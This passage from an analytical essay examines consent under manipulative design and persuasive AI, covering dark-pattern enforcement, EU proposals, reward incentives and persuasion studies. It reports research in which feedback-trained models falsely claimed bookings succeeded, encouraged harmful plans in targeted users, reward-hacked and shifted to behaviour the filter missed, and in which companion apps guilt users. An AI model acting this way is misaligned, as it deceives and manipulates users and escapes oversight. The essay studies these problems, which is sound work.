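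| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Not specified | The regulator must show manipulation, its effect on the decision, and significant harm |

### Fines and settlements

France's data-protection authority has imposed some of the largest fines for cookie notices. It fined Google €150 million at the end of 2021 because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. *Cookiescanner* (2023) cites the fine as a consequence of hiding the option to refuse behind a first page. The authority fined Facebook €60 million for the same practice, and in 2025 it fined Google another €325 million, partly for steering people towards advertising cookies as they created accounts.

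In 2025, the carmaker Honda agreed to pay California's privacy agency $632,500. The agency found, among other things, that Honda's cookie tool took two steps to refuse cookies and one to accept them.

In the biggest case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in 2023 over subscriptions to Prime, its paid membership. The FTC sued mainly under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires sellers to disclose the terms before taking billing details, get "express informed consent" before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people who didn't mean to join, and that cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem.

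In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking billing details before disclosing the terms. Days later, early in the trial, Amazon settled without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers. It must also offer a clear button for declining Prime, and may no longer label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Because Amazon settled, no jury decided how many of those customers had consented. The FTC's case drew heavily on internal documents in which employees discussed unwanted sign-ups, evidence that an outsider could not have obtained by looking at the screens.

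### What the EU may change

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would fill much of the gap in Article 25. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 of the proposal uses wording similar to Article 25 but applies to every trader with an online interface, and that the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases.

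A separate blacklist in the EU's draft Digital Fairness Act would ban certain design patterns in all circumstances. Mediafax's *Abonamente greu de anulat, reduceri false și notificări înșelătoare* reports that the list in a leaked draft included presenting refusal as the wrong choice, repeatedly pressing people to change a choice they have made, and making it disproportionately hard to cancel. The published list also covers preselected options, but Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes that ban as concerning extra payments, quantities and products. The GDPR would still apply to personal data and would prevail in a conflict.

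The proposal would also change who has to produce evidence. Under Article 34, a court or regulator could order a company to show how a practice is designed and how it affects consumers. Failing to do so could count against the company, according to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026). In early December 2026, the proposal still had to pass the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. It would apply 12 months after entering into force.

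The EU's cookie reform, a separate proposal, has shrunk. The Commission wanted to let people set their preferences once, in the browser, and make websites obey them. In June, *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reported that, after intensive lobbying, the Council planned to delete this requirement. Nineteen digital-rights groups urged lawmakers in September to keep it, but the position the Council adopted on 21 October leaves it out, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Council would instead let sites use more kinds of cookies without asking, for example to measure their audience.

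The Council kept a limit on repeated asking. People could refuse with one click, and a site could not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months, according to Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit*. The Commission had proposed six months. A similar wait would stop the surgical robot from pressing a patient who has just refused. But if someone visits hundreds of sites, each could still ask her three times a year. Negotiations can't begin until Parliament has agreed its own position.

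### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
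3. The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind courts, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody intended it to. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, describing it as open about its aims and respectful of people's autonomy.

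The assistant that learned to ask for a user's photographs on bad evenings meets the first three conditions. It probably doesn't meet the fourth, since backing up her photographs does her no significant harm. Under the Act's recitals, harm can build up over time, so a long series of such permissions might qualify, and a system that talked a confused man into signing away his savings surely would. Requiring significant harm is reasonable in a rule about dangerous products, but it leaves out invalid permissions that do no harm.

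### Chatbots that press people to talk or stay

A chatbot can draw out personal information through conversation, without hiding a button. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 502 people talked to chatbots, some of which were instructed to extract personal details. Those chatbots obtained significantly more information than the ordinary ones. The most effective approach was social. The chatbot offered sympathy and stories in return, and people didn't feel they were taking much of a risk.

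In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps. The apps answered more than a third of them with an appeal to guilt, a hint that the user was about to miss something, or a similar tactic. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. These replies are similar to obstructed cancellation, though nothing on the screen stops users from closing the app.

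### Whether the rules reach a conversation

Much of the legal wording is broad enough to cover consent given in conversation. The GDPR accepts a statement as a sign of consent, so a typed or spoken yes has to meet the same conditions as a click. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover interfaces "whether auditory or visual", according to Legal 500. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is less useful because it applies to online platforms, and a private chatbot usually isn't one.

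The proposal also has rules specifically for AI systems. The law firm William Fry explains in *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) that users could switch off features that simulate a personal relationship to keep them engaged. A shopping agent would have to ask its user before each purchase that earns its provider a payment from the seller, even if she had told it to buy without asking. Hana's assistant needed this separate permission when one company ran both the assistant and the booking site. But the proposal leaves the validity of contracts to national law, so breaking these rules would not automatically cancel what a user had agreed to.

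Several of the listed patterns have obvious conversational forms. A chatbot that says "I'll share your calendar with them unless you'd rather I didn't" is using the equivalent of a preselected box, and one that answers every no with another question is hiding the option to refuse. These patterns are harder to find in conversation than on a website. Soe and colleagues could judge a news site from one notice because its visitors saw much the same thing, but a chatbot may shame one user, flatter the next and give a third an honest explanation. A transcript would show what the chatbot said to each user, but not what it had inferred about them or why it asked when it did.

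Auditors can still test a chatbot by giving it the same prompt many times, as De Freitas and colleagues did with goodbye messages. They could simulate a thousand conversations in which a user refuses a request, then count how often the chatbot accepts the refusal and how often it asks again. This would be a conversational version of California's rule that refusing must not be harder than agreeing.

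Companies could also repeat the comparison that Luguri and Strahilevitz made. Suppose a company shows a random tenth of its users a plain request with two equal buttons, and 15 percent agree, while 40 percent of those who talk to the chatbot agree. The conversation produced most of the agreement among the chatbot's users. It may have done so fairly, by giving people good reasons that the plain request left out, so someone would still have to read the conversations to check. This question hardly arises with a cookie notice, because moving a button gives nobody a reason to agree.

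Only the company can run that comparison on its real users, which is another reason to make it prove consent, as the GDPR does, instead of making a regulator prove manipulation. A company could make consent easier to prove by ending each conversation with a fixed screen that states the permission and displays "yes" and "no" with equal prominence. This would establish what the user agreed to and that refusing was easy, but not how the chatbot had led up to the question.

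## Why a system that needs consent may try to produce it

A chatbot can learn to steer people towards saying yes, even if nobody designed it to, when a company rewards it for completing an action and lets it act only with consent.

Suppose an AI agent gains 10 points when it acts with consent, gets 0 when it doesn't act, and loses 100 when it acts without consent. If it asks neutrally, people say yes 30 percent of the time. If it presses them, perhaps by asking again or making them feel guilty, they say yes 90 percent of the time, but the agent loses 1 point for the extra effort. The agent always accepts a final no.

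- Asking neutrally is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3.
- Pressing is worth (0.9 × 10) − 1 = 8.

An agent that maximizes its score will press people to consent without ever breaking the consent rule. Raising the penalty for breaking the rule from 100 to a million makes no difference, because the agent never incurs it. The penalty stops the agent from ignoring people's answers, but doesn't discourage it from influencing them. A consent record like the surgical robot's would show "granted" 90 percent of the time.

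The designer could count answers obtained by pressure as invalid. Suppose the 30 percent who would have agreed anyway give valid consent and the 60 percent who agree only because of the pressure don't. If a checker catches every invalid yes and the agent receives the penalty each time, the expected value of pressing is (0.3 × 10) − (0.6 × 100) − 1 = −58.

If the checker catches a fraction *d* of them, pressing is worth 8 − 66*d*, which still beats asking neutrally unless the checker catches at least 7.6 percent. Even that rate may be hard to reach, because an agent can press people in many ways and its score now favors the ways that the checker misses.

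### When the agent can change what people want

A system that talks to someone for months may change her preferences as well as her answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a mathematical model of this, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect her evaluations. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ.

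In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. Showing them to him turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state.

The *real-time* objective adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, while showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over ten steps, the totals are 100 and 800. The system therefore does best by converting him, even though he objects at first.

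The *initial-preference* objective scores every step by the preferences Bob started with. If he started in his natural state, each conspiracy theory scores −100 however much he comes to enjoy it, so the system leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later recovered by chance, it would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist over his objections.

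Requiring the system to ask Bob first would not remove the incentive under the real-time objective. The system would have to press him for the first yes, but he would give every later one sincerely. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the way a system's objectives can become part of a user's preferences through long interaction.

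Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. They find that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

| Objective | Whose evaluations count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences, and can still reward influence |
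| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person's at the present step, ignoring later ones | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
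| Privileged | Those that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which are correct |
| Unambiguous improvement | Those of every self the person could become, none of whom may do worse than if the system did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Some of these objectives resemble current practice. A recommender system that maximizes clicks over time approximates the real-time objective. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to the final objective, because people give their ratings after reading an answer that may have flattered or misled them.

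Making a system myopic would not stop the agent in the first example from pressing, because it gets its yes in the same conversation.

Adding the consent record to the state let a reward function distinguish a permitted cut from a forbidden one. Adding θ to the state doesn't solve the problem with Bob in the same way, because a reward function that depends on Bob's state of mind still needs a rule for which evaluations to use. If it always uses his current evaluations, it is the real-time objective again. If it uses others, the designer has to choose them. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can express any of these choices if its state includes the full history, but this doesn't show which choice is right.

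They also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will welcome once she has energy. If her case is given the same numbers as Bob's, the two problems are mathematically identical. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. A formula based only on the states, actions and rewards can't match both of these judgments.

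### What models learn from users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such incentives produce manipulation in practice. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained for safety. Other models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on those ratings.

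In one setting, users asked the model to book travel, but the booking tool always failed without users seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another, people asked a therapy chatbot about harmful plans, such as taking drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage such plans. When only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave everyone else ordinary advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change.

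The researchers tried two safeguards. Mixing in safety training data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. An imperfect checker gives an agent an incentive to switch to harmful behavior that the checker tends to miss.

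When Williams and colleagues let a trained therapy model reason privately before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Its written reasoning would therefore be poor evidence that the model had sought consent fairly.

These models are now old, and the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues admit that the simulation is unrealistic in places, but argue that it needs to be realistic for only a few users, since the model learned to target a small minority. Training with simulated users is also a real method, and El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, point to a growing body of work by researchers who consider it promising.

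Meta has trained a language model on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would mark a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of a language model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7 percent more hearts than the version with no weight on hearts, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28 percent more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the version with no weight on hearts.

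The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Because people often left a heart at the end of a conversation, heavy training also led the model to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. It shows that training on real approval can teach a model to produce the sign of approval, though it doesn't show that the model manipulated anyone. The heart predictor also sometimes penalized proper refusals, since users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing.

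Real users sometimes approve of conversations that may harm them, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written, saying "it wasn't me".

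In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A model that Anthropic trained to judge answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and some may like being told what to do. The study also didn't train a model on these ratings, so it can't show what effect such training would have. But it makes Williams and colleagues' central assumption, that some users reward harmful answers, more credible.

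None of these experiments rewarded a model for getting permission. They support the prediction that such a reward would teach a model to pressure people, but they don't show how often this would happen or how strong the effect would be.

### Changing what the agent is rewarded for

A good remedy should discourage pressing without discouraging honest explanation. Suppose the agent in the first example can also explain the benefits and risks fully. Doing so subtracts 1 from its score and gets a yes 60 percent of the time, including from everyone who would have agreed to a neutral request. The table shows the value of each way of asking under the original scoring and four alternatives.

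| Scoring | Ask neutrally | Explain fully | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Equal reward for yes and no | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Judged by earlier preferences | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| No credit for changing the answer | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Judged by people's own rules about influence | 3 | 5 | −58 |

With *equal rewards*, the agent gets 10 for acting after a yes and 10 for leaving the person alone after a no. Pressing the person for a yes now takes effort and earns nothing extra. The same is true of explaining, so the designer has to require explanations separately.

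The rewards for a yes and a no also have to be equal after subtracting the effort of carrying out the action. If that effort amounts to 2, a yes is worth 8 and a no is worth 10, so the agent may gain by discouraging people, as the booking model did. Pressing for a yes is worth 0.6 times the difference between the two rewards, minus 1. A difference below about 1.7 would therefore be harmless in this example, but an extra persuasive sentence takes a chatbot almost no effort, so the harmless difference is probably much smaller in practice. If the agent earned 10 for every answer, it would also gain by asking endless pointless questions. Rewarding it once per task would avoid this.

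Rewarding a system equally for a yes and a no requires fairly little judgment about which influence is legitimate. The designer must decide what people need to hear, but doesn't have to classify every possible sentence as persuasion or pressure. This seems the best remedy for one-off permissions, such as access to a file. Its main weakness is that a company that profits from a yes has little reason to reward its system equally for a no.

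*Judging by earlier preferences* means using the preferences the person had before the system influenced her. In the table, the action has an assumed value of −10 for people who would have refused a neutral request. The agent then gains nothing by changing their answer to yes, but it also loses by acting on a yes that came from honest information. A patient might refuse an operation on Monday, learn that it is safer than she thought, and agree on Friday. The agent would still go by her Monday preferences, which conflicts with her power to consent whenever she chooses.

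A system can also be rewarded for influencing people when it is judged by their earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that follows his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is unhappy.

The designer also has to decide how far back to look. If someone has used a recommender system for ten years, the system may have largely shaped the preferences she had before today's session. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes two attempts to solve this. One uses the preferences a person would have had without the system. The other penalizes "unnatural" shifts, counting as natural those that random recommendations would cause. Random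 recommendations are convenient to simulate, but there is no obvious reason to consider their effects more legitimate than those of a good teacher.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI systems should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences but may sometimes ignore illegitimate ones, and that telling the two apart requires knowing what caused the change. Knowing only when a preference changed isn't enough to determine the cause.

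*Removing credit for changing the answer* means scoring the agent as if people still agreed 30 percent of the time, whatever it said. Ashton and Franklin describe a proposal of this kind by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, which stops an algorithm from using a change in someone's preferences as a means to an end. This removes the agent's incentive to pressure people, but also its incentive to explain. A tutor or therapist scored this way would get no credit for much of its useful work, since most of that work is done by changing what the person thinks.

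This remedy removes the incentive but not necessarily the effect. A chatbot rewarded for being friendly might still flatter someone into agreeing. Forbidding every effect on her preferences would prevent that, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the only option left would be to do nothing. A designer could instead give the system credit for effects produced by accurate information and withhold it for effects produced by guilt. That would preserve useful explanations, but the designer would have to distinguish persuasion from manipulation and model the person well enough to determine which one changed her answer.

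The last remedy lets people draw that line for themselves. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish *meta-preferences* (preferences about what to prefer) from *preference-change preferences* (preferences about how preferences form). Someone who dislikes mushrooms may wish she liked them, and may welcome recipes but not subliminal messages. Diana could ask for nudges when she is tired, and Bob could rule out conspiracy theories. These requests would give a system the information that the mathematics of their two cases leaves out.

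The table's last row covers the case where people accept explanation and reject pressure, and the agent correctly treats the extra 60 percent of answers as invalid. This is the only alternative in which explaining scores best, but that advantage depends on recognising pressure accurately, so it has the same problem as the checker.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender system could predict how an item would change a user and ask whether she accepts the change, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. This would be hard because people often can't judge a change before they have gone through it, and systems can't reliably predict it. Frequent warnings would also cause consent fatigue. If a system influenced people only in ways they had approved in advance, they would lose some of the value of unexpected books and arguments.

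A system might also change people's meta-preferences first and then obey them, as Ashton and Franklin acknowledge. If an agent benefits from permission to influence someone, it has the same reason to press for that permission as for any other. Asking her to approve how it asks doesn't solve the problem, because the agent has the same reason to press for that approval. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, so even a well-meant question can affect the answer.

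One way to stop the regress is to collect a person's first answer through something that has no stake in it, such as a fixed form. She could state which kinds of influence she accepts before she talks to the system, and revise her answers later without its help. This would protect her from the system but not from earlier pressures. The ornament's owner in Pettigrew's example, whose family punished her for wanting things, might sincerely tick a box inviting an assistant to make her more generous, and someone would still have to decide whether the assistant should do so.

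## Whether consent to a highly persuasive AI still counts

Rewarding an AI system for getting people to agree gives it an incentive to press them, but pressing undermines consent only if it works. AI systems now persuade people better than skilled humans do in text conversations, though they are still far from being able to get people to agree to every request.

### How persuasive AI systems are

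*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. Each person chatted by text with an AI system or a human, without being told which. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved them, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

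| Human persuaders | Humans' effect | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

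The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Much of the difference came from donors giving more, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI.

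Most of this wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations was also no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study in *Science*, tested what makes an AI system persuasive. In it, 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Giving a model personal information about the user added less than 1 point to its effect. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked much better. However, the prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

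AI systems can also shift moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discuss some of them with a chatbot that argued for a more lenient or a stricter view. Their ratings moved in the chatbot's direction and had not moved back two weeks later. However, the chatbot argued towards the middle of the scale unless someone had started there, and people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, so the ratings might have moved the same way without the chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this out.

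In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 124 people to one of two versions of the same model. One version reasoned from moral rules and the other from consequences. Each version moved people towards the kind of moral reasoning it used, and most of the change remained after two weeks.

### Experiments closer to consent

These experiments measured attitudes and donations, not consent. Someone whose support for a policy rises from 40 to 54 hasn't given anyone permission to do anything. A donor does give up her claim to the money, but in these experiments she could lose at most £1.

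Signing a petition comes closer to giving consent. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The comparison group had chatted about something unrelated, so a good leaflet might have produced part of this increase. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which suggests that the AI often got people to act on views they already held.

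In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) invited 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4 percent of readers when they used an ordinary search page and 61.2 percent when they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books.

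Getting someone to consent doesn't always take skill. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and Bohns asked people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over for a search, and 100 of 103 did. Most of the people who only imagined the situation thought a reasonable person would refuse. In a second experiment, telling people they could say no did not significantly reduce agreement. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons, not because they don't know their rights. The requests came from a person in the same building, so a request from a chatbot might be easier to refuse.

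### The argument that persuasive power empties consent

Suppose a future system could get almost anyone to agree to almost anything, without threats or lies. The argument that nobody can validly consent to its requests runs as follows:

1. A yes gives permission only if the person could have refused and the answer was her own.
2. A system that can get a yes to almost anything leaves her no real opportunity to refuse.
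3. Her answer then comes from the system's influence and not from her own reasons.
4. So her yes gives the system no permission.

The opening premise fits any theory on which consent exists to give people control. The claim that she has no opportunity to refuse is weaker, because someone who is nearly certain to say yes may still be able to say no. Almost every parent would turn down an offer to buy their child, for example, but nothing prevents them from accepting. She would lose the ability to refuse only if the system's words left her unable to weigh anything against them, as hypnosis is supposed to do.

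The claim that the answer isn't her own is more plausible, but it depends on what the system does. Suppose Hana's phone is nearly full. Her assistant asks whether it may back up her photographs, and she agrees at once because she needs the space. The assistant had a speech ready that would have persuaded her whatever her reasons, but never used it, so her yes is plainly her own. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases like this in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise.

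A system's power to persuade doesn't by itself cancel consent. The argument that it does works at most against *manufactured consent*, a yes that the party seeking consent produced through influence that would have worked whatever the person's own reasons were.

None of the experiments comes close to showing that AI systems can manufacture consent at will. Even after talking to the most persuasive systems, more than half of those who had opposed a proposal still didn't support it. The forum post *Risks from AI persuasion* describes much more persuasive systems. People would know that such a system might be lying to them, talk to it anyway, and half the time come away trusting it more than their other sources of information.

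### What a yes is evidence of

One reason to discount manufactured consent is that it carries little information. Call a proposal good if it would suit the person by her own standards, and suppose that half of all proposals are good. If people say yes to 80 percent of good proposals and 10 percent of bad ones, the chance that a proposal is good, given a yes, is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89.

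Suppose a persuasive system gets a yes to 97 percent of good proposals and 90 percent of bad ones. The same calculation gives a 0.52 probability that an accepted proposal is good, barely more than the 0.50 we started with. The table also includes a system that explains good proposals very well but can't persuade people to accept bad ones.

| How people answer | Yes to good proposals | Yes to bad proposals | Chance it is good after a yes | Chance it is good after a no |
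|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without special persuasion | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| To a system that can sell anything | 97% | 90% | 52% | 23% |
| To a system that only explains well | 97% | 10% | 91% | 3% |

Getting a yes to a proposal from the system that can sell anything is almost no evidence of the proposal's quality, but a refusal is still highly informative. People refuse only 6.5 percent of its requests, and about three-quarters of those are bad proposals. This is a good reason not to let such a system ask again after a refusal, since another attempt would probably turn the refusal into a yes and lose that information.

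But the calculation doesn't show that the yes fails to give permission. Suppose an easygoing man lends his tools to anyone who asks. We can't learn from his yes whether a particular loan is good for him, but the borrowers still have his permission. The earlier cases of foolish tattoos and secret wishes also suggest that consent is more than evidence of what people want or need.

Nobody should therefore cite consent to a highly persuasive AI as proof that the proposal was good. For example, a company couldn't defend a contract by pointing out that 95 percent of customers accepted it, and a hospital's ethics board couldn't treat a high rate of agreement as a sign that patients had judged a trial worthwhile.

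### Who controls the answer

We can better explain why manufactured consent fails if we treat consent as a person's control over what others may do, rather than as evidence. The man with the tools controls who may use them. If he decided tomorrow to keep them at home, he would say no and the neighbours would have to respect that. But if a system could get a yes from him whatever he had decided and whatever his reasons, the system would control who may use his tools, even though the words still came from him. It would in effect be granting itself permission, and nobody can waive another person's claims without that person's authority.

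This explanation applies even if the system asks only for good things. Suppose it persuades people to accept operations they need, by a method that would have worked equally well if they hadn't needed them. The patients' welfare might still justify the operations, but the hospital couldn't appeal to their consent. The hospital would be like the clinic whose brain device made its patient approve of whatever the clinic had done.

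Control comes in degrees, which makes the explanation harder to apply. If people accept 97 percent of good proposals and 90 percent of bad ones, their own reasons still make some difference, and there is no obvious point at which their consent stops counting. It seems reasonable to require more control when more is at stake, so the same yes might be enough for a photo backup but not for surgery. Courts would need a clearer rule, and would probably have to examine the method a system used instead of measuring how much control each person had left.

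### Doctors, true reasons and refusing to listen

Patients nearly always agree to what good doctors propose, too, and their consent counts. A high rate of agreement can reflect good proposals. If 95 percent of what a doctor proposes is good, and patients accept 97 percent of the good proposals and 10 percent of the bad ones, they will accept about 93 percent of her proposals overall. Each yes still raises the chance that the proposal is good from 95 to 99.5 percent.

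The objection is more troublesome if many patients would agree to anything their doctor proposed. Their answers would then vary as little as those a highly persuasive system gets. But a patient who defers to her doctor usually has reasons, such as the doctor's training and duty to mention alternatives. She would probably stop deferring if she learned that the doctor earned a bonus for every operation. Her answer therefore still depends on her own reasons, which determine whom she trusts. An AI system could earn trust in the same way, but a company that hides that it trained the system to get agreement takes away the user's chance to reconsider that trust.

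A second objection is that persuading someone with true reasons respects her, however well it works. If a neighbour says the building is on fire, almost everyone will agree to leave. They keep control of the decision because they would have stayed if there had been no fire. For the same reason, a patient who accepts an operation after hearing a fair account of its risks has validly consented, even if every patient who hears it accepts.

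But true statements don't always amount to a fair account. In experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory using only accurate claims, it still raised people's belief by 4.6 points out of 100, although fact-checking classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. About 6 percent of the model's claims were false despite the instruction, which may explain part of the effect. Selecting true facts that all favor the theory probably explains some of the rest.

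People also can't easily tell when a system says something false. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, whether people felt a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Information also isn't always what gets people to agree. In the petition experiments, telling the AI to concentrate on facts about the issue changed attitudes more than most other strategies but did the least to increase signing. So a company can't show that people agreed because of the true things its system said just by showing that it said nothing false.

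The last objection is that people can refuse to listen, so someone who knowingly chooses to hear a sales pitch bears some responsibility for being persuaded. This is fair when she knows that the system is promoting something and can leave without losing anything else. But when the chatbot was promoting sponsored books, only 22 percent of readers reported noticing any bias. When Salvi and colleagues warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5 percent still chose one, a drop that was not statistically significant. Leaving is also harder when an assistant manages someone's calendar and messages, because she would lose that help too.

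Agreeing to listen doesn't mean accepting every method of persuasion. The Reddit users in the Zurich experiment had invited strangers to argue with them, but not to invent a history of trauma to win the argument.

### Whether the system could have obtained the opposite answer

One possible test for manufactured consent is whether the same system could have got the opposite answer from the same person. If an assistant could have talked Hana into refusing the backup as easily as into accepting it, her answer seems to reflect its aims rather than hers.

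Some systems seem able to shift people's views in either direction. Costello and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. It raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. Two versions of a model, one that reasoned from rules and one that reasoned from consequences, also moved people in different directions.

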